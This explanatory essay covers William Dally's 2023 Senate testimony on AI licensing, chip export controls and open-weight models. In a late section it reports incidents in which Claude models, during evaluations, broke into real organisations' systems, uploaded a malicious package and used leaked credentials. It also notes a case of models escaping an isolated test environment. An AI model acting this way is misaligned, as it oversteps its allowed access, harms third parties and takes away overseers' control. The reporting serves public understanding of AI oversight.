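# William Dally's "genie is out of the bottle" testimony to the US Senate, September 2023

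## The hearing and the licensing proposal before it

William Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in chips for artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 September 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that was preparing a law on AI. He ended his short opening statement by saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and that no nation controls a chokepoint to AI development, meaning a step in making AI that so few suppliers control that a government can block it. He concluded that safe AI needs cooperation among many countries. The senators, however, wanted a more domestic remedy, a new American agency to license the most advanced AI models, and the president of Microsoft, who testified alongside Dally, agreed with them.

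Whether a license can work depends on what there is to control, so it helps to begin there.

### Models, weights and chips

An AI model such as GPT-4, which powered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer feeds the program huge quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that large companies were paying tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level of their time, are at the top of that range. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone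 with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Deployment is the separate step of putting a model to use or offering it to others.

Some developers keep their models' weights private. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on servers it controlled, so customers could send the model questions but never had a copy. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight" (the witnesses in 2023 usually said "open source"). Amodei told the senators that a company that keeps the weights can watch how people use the model, change what the model will do, or cut off a user who abuses it, but can do none of this after an uncontrolled release. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who pioneered many of the methods behind these systems, added that adapting a published model to a new purpose, such as playing an internet troll, is very cheap compared with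 training one, which costs about a hundred million dollars.

Training and running a model both take AI chips, processors that can do a huge number of calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company invented in 1999 to draw the images in computer games. Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, Nvidia's own account of the day, traces how GPUs came to be used for AI. In 2006 the company's CUDA software opened the chips to other kinds of computing, and in 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition, on just two of them. Nvidia does not manufacture the chips itself. Amodei named TSMC, in Taiwan, as an important player in manufacturing, and said that a very large fraction of the chips pass through Taiwan on their way to the customer.

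Unlike a file of model weights, a chip must be physically manufactured and shipped, and governments have long experience controlling physical goods. They usually do this through export controls, which forbid or restrict selling a technology to certain countries or buyers. In October 2022, almost a year before Dally testified, the Biden administration used existing legal powers to block the sale to China of some high-performance chips and some equipment for making them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called this "a first step".

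### The two earlier hearings

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had eleven members. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led it with its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. Both were former state attorneys general who believed that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. A subcommittee cannot make law by itself, but it can collect sworn testimony and draft a bill, and Blumenthal described the three AI hearings of 2023 as steps toward legislation.

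Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was the main witness at the first hearing, on 16 May. Blumenthal opened it by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken in a software clone of his voice. In the record, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for independent scientists to examine the systems before release, much as in a clinical trial.

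The witnesses on 25 July were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and all three favored some form of advance check on AI systems. Bengio and Russell supported licensing. Russell also supported a national agency and said regulators should be able to force a system off the market if it broke the rules. Amodei wanted new models to pass a battery of safety tests before the public could use them.

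At the same hearing, seven weeks before Dally spoke, Amodei told Hawley that the production of AI systems had "bottlenecks", much more in chips and chipmaking equipment than in software, and that the United States should secure them. Blumenthal then brought up LLaMA, a Meta model whose first version had leaked. Amodei thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that development was heading somewhere very dangerous. As an immediate remedy, Bengio proposed that companies stop releasing large trained models, which was feasible because very few companies could make them. Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore heard from people in the field, before Dally testified to them, that chokepoints existed and that the most worrying models had not yet left their makers' control.

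### The framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their outline for a law on 8 September 2023, four days before the hearing (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The outline is one page long and has five headings. Blumenthal hoped to turn it into legislation by the end of the year.

The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal begins with licensing. A company that developed a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, or a model for high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body and meet its licensing requirements. The senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a general-purpose model and facial recognition as their example of a high-risk use. Even a modest facial recognition program would be covered because of its use. To hold a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, handle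 data properly and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and it would report on AI's economic effects, such as those on employment. It would share enforcement with other authorities, possibly including state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to keep the industry from capturing it.

A statute would have needed much more detail. The senators set no threshold of capability above which a general-purpose model counts as sophisticated. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in its broadly favorable commentary, *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, that any bill would have to include specific criteria for the systems that need a license. It is also unclear whether a company would need permission to train a model or only to release it. The duties apply to companies "developing" models, but the testing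 comes before deployment, which suggests but does not establish that the senators meant release.

The framework also has no provision specifically for open-weight models. A license binds a developer, but it is hard to see what it could do about weights that other people have already downloaded, so the plan made most sense if the models that mattered were not yet in circulation. Blumenthal plainly thought they were not, since he said in opening the hearing that Congress had to act before "this horse" got "out of the barn".

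The second heading is liability. Companies would be legally responsible when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that a court can recognize. Injured people could sue them directly as well as rely on the oversight body. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

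Under the heading of national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross violations of human rights. This part of the proposal was most directly relevant to Nvidia's business. It assumed that the United States could keep this technology from those countries, which Dally disputed.

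The remaining two headings cover transparency and the protection of consumers and children. Under the first, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and of serious failures. Under the second, companies deploying AI in high-risk settings would have to build in "safety brakes", a term the senators used to include telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. People would control how AI systems use their personal data. The framework also calls for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but gives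 no details.

### Three witnesses and their interests

Dally had joined Nvidia in January 2009 after twelve years at Stanford University, where he chaired the computer science department, and he knew well how chips and models work. He also represented a company with a great deal at stake. Nvidia told the senators that more than 40,000 companies used its platforms. The export controls of October 2022 had closed off part of the Chinese market, and the framework proposed that Congress write such limits into law. Nvidia therefore had a motive to argue that blocking chip sales is futile. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it against evidence from other sources.

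On the same day, Nvidia endorsed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, along with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Seven other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had signed up in July. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the signatories promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to help users recognize AI-generated content. They also promised to protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal insiders. The White House described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system" and considered it vital that companies release them only intentionally. This promise is slightly at odds with Dally's genie remark, because a company that agrees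 to guard unreleased weights accepts that some of the technology is still contained. The two are compatible if Dally meant the algorithms and models already in circulation. The commitments were not enforceable, a weakness that Blumenthal had pointed out when the first companies signed.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, described the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI. Microsoft also rents out computing power through its data centers, and in July Hawley had cited press reports that its stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. A licensing requirement for models like GPT-4 would therefore have applied early to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. Smith still supported licensing, though a company of Microsoft's size can afford the process more easily than a start-up can.

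Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had researched law and technology for a decade and had no product to sell. He warned the senators against "half measures" and wanted much stronger rules than most of those in their proposal.

### What the senators asked about

The hearing lasted two hours and seventeen minutes, and seven senators took part. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows that most of them spent their time on topics other than whether anyone can control the spread of AI.

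Hawley spent three rounds of questions on Smith and asked none of Dally, the chief scientist of the leading chip supplier. The first two were about children. Microsoft let users as young as 13 talk to its Bing chatbot, and Hawley, citing an article about the chatbot urging a New York Times writer to leave his wife, pressed Smith to raise the age to 18. Smith would not commit to that and said an eighth grader should be able to get help with algebra. Hawley then turned to jobs. Smith had predicted that AI would take over the drive-through order window, and Hawley asked whether it was progress for blue-collar workers to lose even that. His questions about China came close to Dally's subject but stayed on Microsoft. He wanted the company to close its research centers there and accused it of helping to advance Chinese facial recognition by releasing a database of ten million faces in 2016. Smith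 replied that the Chinese capability was homegrown and that China brought in only 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue.

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was concerned with elections, and had introduced a bill that day with Hawley and two other senators to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. She first asked Dally about scams, describing a family she knew, with a child deployed in the Marines, who had received a call from a fake voice asking for money. Dally recommended systems in which a camera or recorder signs what it captures, so that people can check whether a recording is genuine. She later asked him about Nvidia's deal to pay for the Getty Images pictures on which it trained a model, and about the company's new commitments at the White House.

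Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked about disinformation after the recent fire on Maui, where residents had read that they should not sign up for federal disaster aid. Smith said that people who regularly spread Russian propaganda had discouraged victims from seeking help, and that a campaign Microsoft believed China had directed blamed the fire on an American weather weapon. Hirono also asked which jobs AI would eliminate. The talk of half measures puzzled her, and she said she could not tell what a full measure would be for a technology that anybody can use for anything.

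John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness whether people have a right to know when a "robot" produced what they are reading or watching, and who owns the robot. Dally said yes to labeling in most cases but would not require disclosure of the owner. Kennedy had a bill on this subject with Senator Schatz. He thought most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better if it did not make it worse first. He said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a comprehensive bill and would more likely take "baby steps".

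Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about Chinese influence campaigns and about surveillance in China and Iran. She noticed Dally reacting and invited him to comment. He said that Nvidia had to be very careful in choosing its customers, and she did not pursue the subject.

Only two senators took up Dally's claim itself, both well into the hearing's second round. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how any of this could work without international law, and Blumenthal returned to the chip controls.

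## Dally's argument and the senators' answers

Dally made his argument in a few sentences at the end of his opening statement. He also submitted a longer written version, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), in which he put the conclusion first and said that it followed from "two foundational truths". Put in logical order, the steps are:

1. The AI genie is already out of the bottle. The industry is international, researchers publish their algorithms, software can go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button", and many development tools and foundational models (large models on which others build products) are open.
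2. No nation, "and certainly no company", controls a chokepoint. American computing platforms have competitors around the world, and other countries are developing AI systems "with or without U.S. components" that they will offer on the world market.
3. Safe and trustworthy AI therefore requires many countries to cooperate on norms and regulations, "or it will not be effective".

Dally's argument needed both premises, because if the software were freely available but only the United States could supply the machines to run it, the United States could still set conditions on everyone else's use of it.

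The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that a country cannot make a technology safe through its own rules if it cannot keep others from having it. This is plausible for harms that cross borders, such as a virus that someone designs abroad with a model's help, but much less plausible for most of what the senators asked about that afternoon. An American rule on medical chatbots protects American patients whatever other countries do, and Dally wrote that such a chatbot must comply with Food and Drug Administration rules. So even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only for risks that people or systems abroad can bring into the country.

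### What Dally was willing to regulate

Dally did not oppose all regulation, or even all licensing. He pointed out in his written testimony that driving, flying, medicine, banking and engineering all require licenses, and concluded that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said at the hearing that they "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary". This changed a recommendation into a possibility, and no senator asked him about it. Dally had to shorten his text for the hearing, but that doesn't explain the change, since the spoken phrase is longer than the written one.

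In both versions, the license covers a service in a particular sector. The senators' framework would also have licensed developers of general-purpose models, regardless of use. Ossoff asked Dally where the law should draw the line between models that need a license for deployment and models that anyone may deploy freely. Dally called it a tough question, because the risks had to be balanced against keeping the United States ahead, and academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea should not face huge barriers. He proposed drawing the line by application. He contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure, which can cause a patient's death, with one that controls a building's temperature, which can at worst waste some power or leave people uncomfortable. These examples are easy because each model does one job, but GPT-4 does thousands. If a hospital used GPT-4, then under Dally's rule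 the hospital, or whoever sold it a product built on the model, would presumably need the license, not OpenAI.

Dally's written testimony is more cautious about frontier models than his opening statement. He used "frontier models" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a coming generation of "gigantic-scale" models that would vastly exceed anything available in 2023. He wrote that these might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities" and that developers should not "unleash models before they are safe". He left both remarks out of his opening statement. In Nvidia's own account, Finkle nevertheless understood Dally to suggest that checking the safety of such models is a natural role for regulators.

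Dally also changed his conclusion when he spoke. He had written that cooperation had to include "every major power", which meant that any of them, including China, could make the effort ineffective by staying out. At the hearing he asked for "multilateral and multi-stakeholder cooperation", which includes companies and other groups besides governments but does not specify which governments. A group of allied countries could therefore satisfy the spoken version.

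### Copying a model and training the next one

Ossoff then asked all three witnesses how any of this could work without international law. He imagined a model made to help a relatively unsophisticated person build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. He said the model would be fairly light to transport once trained, and that stopping its spread would take an "inconceivable" level of internet surveillance. He added that someone might load it onto a device that was no longer online.

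Dally agreed that models are very portable. The parameters of most models, "even the very large ones", would fit on a large USB drive, and people could train them in a data center anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments can effectively regulate the use and deployment of a model but will find it hard to regulate its creation, "because if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". He wanted the best people to keep creating models in the United States and feared that regulation would drive them away.

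A worked example shows how much of this is right. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was among the leading open-weight models at the time of the hearing, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are, near enough, the weights.) A common format stores each one in two bytes:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB).

Dally was correct about copying, since the model's weights fit on a portable drive and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about 19 minutes. Running the model is harder but still within reach of a small group. It takes two of Nvidia's A100 data-center chips or six high-end gaming cards, according to *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024). Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, cuts the total to 35 GB, and the model then runs on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory,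 according to *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025).

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on A100s, or about 36 days on 2,000 chips running without a break. The two A100s that suffice to run the finished model would need some 98 years to do the same amount of computation, even if they had enough memory for training. Meta's researchers wrote that high computational requirements had limited the development of large language models to "a few players", and that other companies would not have to bear the cost of training these models because Meta was releasing them.

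These two remarks are consistent. Once a developer has paid to train a model and published the weights, everyone else can use it without paying for the training, and the genie is out for that model. But nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet, or one whose weights the developer has kept. For example, Meta also trained a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters, but held it back because there had not been time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. The file would have been even easier to copy than the larger one, but nobody outside Meta had it.

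The models already in circulation by September 2023 were also well short of the best. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Touvron and colleagues reported a score of 68.9 for the largest Llama 2 and 86.4 for GPT-4, and on a programming test the scores were 29.9 and 67.0. The gap is wider still for frontier models, which Dally defined as vastly exceeding anything then available and which therefore could not already be in circulation. Gary Marcus had distinguished between released and future models before the same subcommittee in May, using the same metaphor. "Some genies are already out", he said, but there are "more genies yet to come from more bottles", as quoted in *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*.

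The genie premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Dally drew, which is that a government can't recall a published model. To show that a government can't control the training of the next one, Dally needed the claim about chokepoints, because people can only use "a data center anywhere in the world" if they can get the chips to fill it.

Dally's advice to regulate use also does little for the case Ossoff raised. A hospital or a bank is easy to find, has a reputation to protect, and will generally obey a rule about how it may use AI. Someone who wants to make a weapon is already ignoring the law, and if that person runs a copied model offline, the authorities may never learn of it. For a model that dangerous, the useful time to intervene is before the weights leave the developer, and Dally had said little about that stage beyond the cautious passage in his written testimony.

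### Whether chips are a chokepoint

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal offered two precedents. One was civil aviation, which Smith had brought up earlier. When Boeing had to redesign the 737 MAX after it crashed, Blumenthal said, airlines around the world looked to the United States for the redesign and the approval. The other was nuclear technology. The United States cooperates with other countries, including some adversaries, on nuclear safety, but does everything in its power to stop American companies from helping the Chinese or Russian nuclear programs, partly by restricting the sale of "chokepoint technologies" for enrichment. Blumenthal asked how the country should draw a similar line for AI hardware, since, as Dally had observed, the technology spreads so easily.

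Dally replied that the analogy fails because "there really isn't a chokepoint". Nvidia was not the only maker of chips that can do AI ("I wish we were, but we're not"), and customers who could not buy from it would go to other companies in the United States, Asia or Europe. He also argued that export controls would damage the American industry as well as fail to stop foreign AI. A chip's usefulness depends mostly on its software, he said, and programmers write for whichever chip is standard. If the standard chip came to be made in Singapore, for example, programmers would switch to it, it would become dominant, and leadership of the field would move there too. Dally still allowed that national security had to be weighed against these concerns.

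He did not answer the aviation precedent, which challenges his conclusion more directly. It suggests that one country with a respected regulator can set a standard that others adopt, so a national law could come first and cooperation could follow. This works for airlines because they want to buy Boeing's planes and fly them into other countries. It might also work for AI companies that want American customers, but it would not work for a government building a military system in secret.

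Dally's list of alternative chip suppliers is weaker than it sounds. It included other American companies, but American export controls bind them too. Gordon (2023) noted in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* that Nvidia and its American rival AMD both disclosed in September 2022 that the government had barred them from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese companies. The remaining alternatives were in Asia and Europe, where Dally named no company or product. Gordon also cited a report that Chinese companies were hurrying to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips before new controls came in. They would have had less reason to hurry if they thought they could easily get equally good chips elsewhere.

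The title of Gordon's article comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection. Less than two weeks before Dally testified, Suleyman called Nvidia's chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" and proposed that the United States require every buyer to accept at least the White House's voluntary commitments. Nvidia, which had invested in Inflection that June, declined to comment on the proposal. Up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from China, and its chief financial officer had warned in August that, in the long term, restrictions would mean "a permanent loss of opportunity" for the United States.

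Dally wrote that Nvidia provided more than 300 libraries of ready-made code built on its CUDA software and had attracted over four million developers. He noted that OpenAI had developed GPT-3 on thousands of the company's GPUs. If software is what makes a chip useful, a country that loses access to Nvidia loses all of this as well, and its programmers face years of work to replace it. The importance of software makes Dally's long-run warning credible, but it also makes a control likely to hurt in the short run.

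The term "chokepoint" is perhaps misleading because it suggests all-or-nothing control. Dally conceded that American products might be the most energy-efficient, the most cost-effective and the easiest to use. These advantages matter at the scale of Llama 2, where a chip half as fast would need about 3.4 million hours for the same training run, with correspondingly higher hardware and electricity costs. A government that can't block its rivals may still be able to slow them down and raise their costs. Dally's testimony doesn't address this weaker kind of control, which is arguably the kind the senators could realistically have hoped for.

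In a written question after the hearing, Hawley asked what would happen to Nvidia's supply of chips if Taiwan were invaded tomorrow. Dally replied in one sentence in *Questions for the Record* (2023) that if its Taiwanese suppliers stopped work, Nvidia would have to buy many of its parts and services elsewhere. He did not say whether anyone else could supply them. The answer is awkward given his testimony that AI has no chokepoint, although Washington cannot necessarily control a supplier that Nvidia depends on. Asked how the United States could remain the leader in AI, he recommended keeping markets worldwide open to American firms.

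Earlier in the afternoon, in an exchange with Blackburn about surveillance, Dally had said that Nvidia chooses its customers carefully and tries to sell to people with good commercial purposes, not to those who would oppress others. He did not explain how the company checks. His answer is also hard to reconcile with what he later told Blumenthal. Refusing a sale keeps Nvidia from contributing to oppression, but it protects people only if the customer can't easily buy elsewhere, which would mean Nvidia's chips are harder to replace than Dally claimed. Smith made the moral case for refusing such sales even if the customer could buy elsewhere, and Hartzog agreed with him.

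### The "science fiction" premise

Dally's preference for regulating use also depends on his view of what AI can do. Some people fear that frontier models will become artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and escape human control. Dally called uncontrollable general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He reasoned that an AI model is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and it can do harm only if someone connects the output to something harmful. A model that answers questions might explain how to fly an aircraft, but it could not commandeer one. He wrote that an AI system "resides exactly where we put it" and can do only what people train it to do. If he is right, the danger arises when people use a model, and there is little reason to restrict its training.

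Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent that. He had expressed a similar view at the July hearing, which he opened by warning of AI programmed to resist being turned off and saying that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In his question, he misquoted Dally as having dismissed "autonomous" AI. Dally corrected him, noting that autonomous vehicles already use AI all the time. Dally's remedy was to keep "a human in the loop", so that a person stands between a model's output and any grievous harm it could cause. His vehicle example fits this remedy somewhat poorly, because a self-driving car can kill someone without a person having approved its actions.

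Dally's written testimony also contains two claims that conflict, at least if training a model means teaching it what its makers intended. He wrote that a model "can do only what we train it to do", but also that it may have unexpected and hard-to-detect capabilities. He recognized part of the problem, and wrote that even where people cannot predict what a model will do, the way they build and connect it limits what it can do.

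Events three years later tested that claim. Anthropic's September 2026 paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human intervened between the models' actions. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

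The incidents are consistent with part of Dally's claim. The models affected only what they were connected to, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models also kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they did, so these incidents were very different from a machine seizing power. But Dally's safeguard requires people to know what a model is connected to, and here they were wrong. They believed that the model could not reach anything real, so they had no reason to put a person between its output and the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also describes a separate case, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which several models broke out of a test environment that really was isolated.

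Keeping a human in the loop is also harder than it was in 2023, when most people used AI by typing a question and reading the answer. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. When the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, because no human staff could have read that many. All four incidents happened in tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, so rules limited to use and deployment, the stages that Dally told Ossoff a government can effectively regulate, might not have covered them.

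## How Smith and Hartzog framed licensing

Brad Smith agreed with Dally that the law should concentrate on deployment. Dally favored licensing particular uses of AI, such as medical ones, but Smith also wanted to require licenses to release the most capable models and to operate the data centers that ran them. Woodrow Hartzog supported licensing as one part of a much stricter body of law.

### Smith's three layers

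In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) divided AI into three layers with different rules for each. The top layer consists of the applications people use, such as ChatGPT. Smith thought existing law covered much of what could go wrong there. For example, a bank may not reject a mortgage applicant because of race or gender, even if it uses AI to assess the application. At the hearing he went further and asked for licenses for high-risk uses as well as for advanced models. But he did not want one agency to take over everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration should continue to approve drugs and would itself have to learn to assess AI.

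The models sit below the applications. Most do a single job, such as translating text, and Smith saw no need for new legislation on those. He made an exception for a small class of "highly capable" frontier models, whose behavior is hard to predict. In many cases, developers can find the limits of what these models can do only in practice, for example through a controlled release to users. Dally had also written about unexpected capabilities. Smith concluded from them that self-regulation was not enough and that Congress should consider requiring developers of frontier models to get a license.

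A licensed developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Monitoring would continue after release, and the regulator could limit how widely the developer deployed the model, depending on the remaining risks. Smith used the word "may" for most of these measures, so they read more as options than as a draft law.

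The bottom layer is the cloud, the data centers full of AI chips where developers train and run their models. Smith wanted to license the operators of these data centers. They would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, under a know-your-customer rule borrowed from banking, establish who was using their services. Developers of highly capable models would have a matching duty to "know the cloud", which meant using only licensed data centers. An AI system that controlled something like a power grid would also have to run in a licensed data center. Its developer would build in a safety brake, like the one that catches an elevator if its cable fails, and the data center would provide a second brake as a backup.

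If OpenAI trained a successor to GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centers under these rules, it would have to tell the regulator about the training run, test the model and obtain a license before releasing it. Microsoft would need its own license for the data centers and would have to know who was using the model there. If an electricity company then put the model in charge of its grid, the company would have to show that it could switch the system off.

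### A license to deploy

Ossoff asked whether the license would be to train a model to a certain level, to sell access to it, or to buy and use it. Smith replied that the answer might vary but that "mostly" it should be a license to deploy. He added that a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that the authority could follow the work as it might when a company builds a new airliner.

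Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model itself would need one before anyone could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. Before Boeing can sell a new plane to United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that it is safe, and he imagined something similar for a future "GPT-12". The developer would therefore need the license, whereas Dally's rule put the burden on whoever used a model for something dangerous. Smith's version suits general-purpose models better, since a regulator can examine the model once instead of leaving thousands of hospitals and banks to discover the same fault.

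The comparison with aircraft is weaker once a model has been released, because regulators can ground a plane that turns out to be unsafe but can't recall an open-weight model. The decision to allow deployment of such a model would be final, so the tests beforehand would have to be much better than those for a model that its developer can withdraw.

A license to deploy also comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during development. Notice of a training run lets an authority monitor it, but Smith did not tell Ossoff that the authority could stop it. His written testimony is broader, calling for the licensing regime to require both "development and deployment" to meet safety objectives, with "multiple other checkpoints along the way". Depending on what happened at those checkpoints, the regime could in effect require a license to train, or it could restrict training very little.

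### Smith's doubts about open models

Smith was less sure about who would need a license. Ossoff asked whether the law should cover whichever models are most powerful at the time or set a fixed threshold of capability. Smith called this one of the critical questions and said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on it. He said that a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and that it was expensive to create and relatively easy to regulate because there were only one, two or ten like it.

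Smith then imagined an academic at Hartzog's university who builds an open-source model that does only four things well. It needs fewer Nvidia chips and less data, but someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the planet. A threshold based on general capability or cost would miss this model, and one low enough to catch it might also catch many harmless research projects. Smith called the problem a "conundrum". In writing, he said Congress would have to consider deeply the effect on open-source models, among other matters, before designing a license.

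Smith's partial solution was to build safety systems into Microsoft's data centers, so that customers could run open models there but not use them for that kind of harm. This would help with customers who rent computing power, but not with someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine, which may not need to be very powerful if the model is small and specialized. Smith seems to have known that his scheme is strongest for large, closed models.

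### The cloud as a control point

Dally had told the senators that no nation controls a chokepoint. In his written testimony, Smith called the cloud "a key control point" for highly capable models, because they need far more computing power, more specialized chips and more engineering skill than ordinary software. Both claims can be true, since a government can license data centers in its own territory even if rival ones exist abroad. Smith also made a proposal for data centers abroad.

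According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Blumenthal that the United States led the world in GPU chips from companies like Nvidia, cloud infrastructure from companies like Microsoft, and foundation models from companies like OpenAI. He suggested a single export control regime that "weaves those three things together". As an example, he set China aside and described a country about which Washington has "some qualms" but where it would still like people to use American technology. The government could let Nvidia export chips to that country if they went into a trusted, licensed company's data center. The model would run securely there, the operator would know its customers, and certain uses would be prohibited.

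Smith's plan is a cleverer answer to Dally than a ban would have been. Dally warned that customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, and that programmers would follow them. Under Smith's plan, Nvidia still makes the sale, programmers keep writing for its chips, and the United States keeps some say over what happens to the chips. The plan would also be good for Microsoft, which sells the kind of data center service it would require. Dally's premise still applies to some extent, because a country that dislikes the conditions can turn to alternatives if they are good enough. The conditions can therefore only be as strict as the American lead allows.

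Blumenthal saw a related gap in the existing controls. Most AI companies rent their computing power, he said, so a foreign buyer who could not import chips might lease them from a cloud provider. Someone renting out a supercomputer needs to make sure the customer is not the Chinese army. Smith had already supported know-your-customer rules in his exchange with Blackburn, and he told Ossoff that banks had followed them for 30 years. The rules were imperfect, he said, but had done a lot of good against terrorist and criminal uses of money.

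Smith was closer to Dally on international cooperation but wanted less of it. He expected coordination to come from "like-minded governments" rather than from global governance, at least in the first years. In his written testimony, he explained that these governments might recognize each other's safety evaluations, as countries do in civil aviation, where common standards let a plane fly from Brussels to New York "without being re-fitted over the Atlantic". Such a group could start without China. It would not restrain China, but Smith was also counting on export controls to do that.

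### "Somebody else will"

Smith then responded to Dally's point that customers refused by Nvidia would go to its competitors. He said he understood the argument that there is no need to worry about supplying a technology if "somebody else will", but that a company or a country needs to be clear about how it wants others to use its technology. He did not want to look back after retiring and say that Microsoft had done something bad because otherwise someone else would have done it. If the company lost some business by refusing to help people abuse others' rights, he said, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business".

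Smith's principle is hard to fault, but while Dally was predicting what export controls would achieve, Smith was saying what a decent company should refuse to do. Such a refusal, like Nvidia's care in choosing its customers, protects people only if the other suppliers are worse, slower or more expensive, and Smith offered no evidence that they were.

Smith had also used a similar argument earlier in the afternoon. When Hawley urged Microsoft to leave China, Smith asked whether General Motors should keep its Chinese data with an American company or a Chinese one, and said that Microsoft should be there to protect it. He implied that if Microsoft left, somebody else would run the data center less safely. Hawley replied that he didn't want General Motors building cars in China in the first place. The exchange shows that Smith too thought it mattered who would supply a service instead, at least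 when the service was harmless. He was not being inconsistent, because guarding a carmaker's trade secrets is different from equipping a police force.

Hartzog praised Smith's answer and added that if a technology was dangerous enough that its spread was a worry, lawmakers should ask again whether it ought to exist. He said the United States should lead by example because it should not want to join a race to violate human rights.

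### Hartzog's half measures

Mazie Hirono could not tell what a full measure would be. Hartzog gave his clearest definition later, when he told Blumenthal that a half measure is necessary but not sufficient. He said it risks giving people the illusion that lawmakers have done enough, and does not change the business model and financial incentives that caused the trouble.

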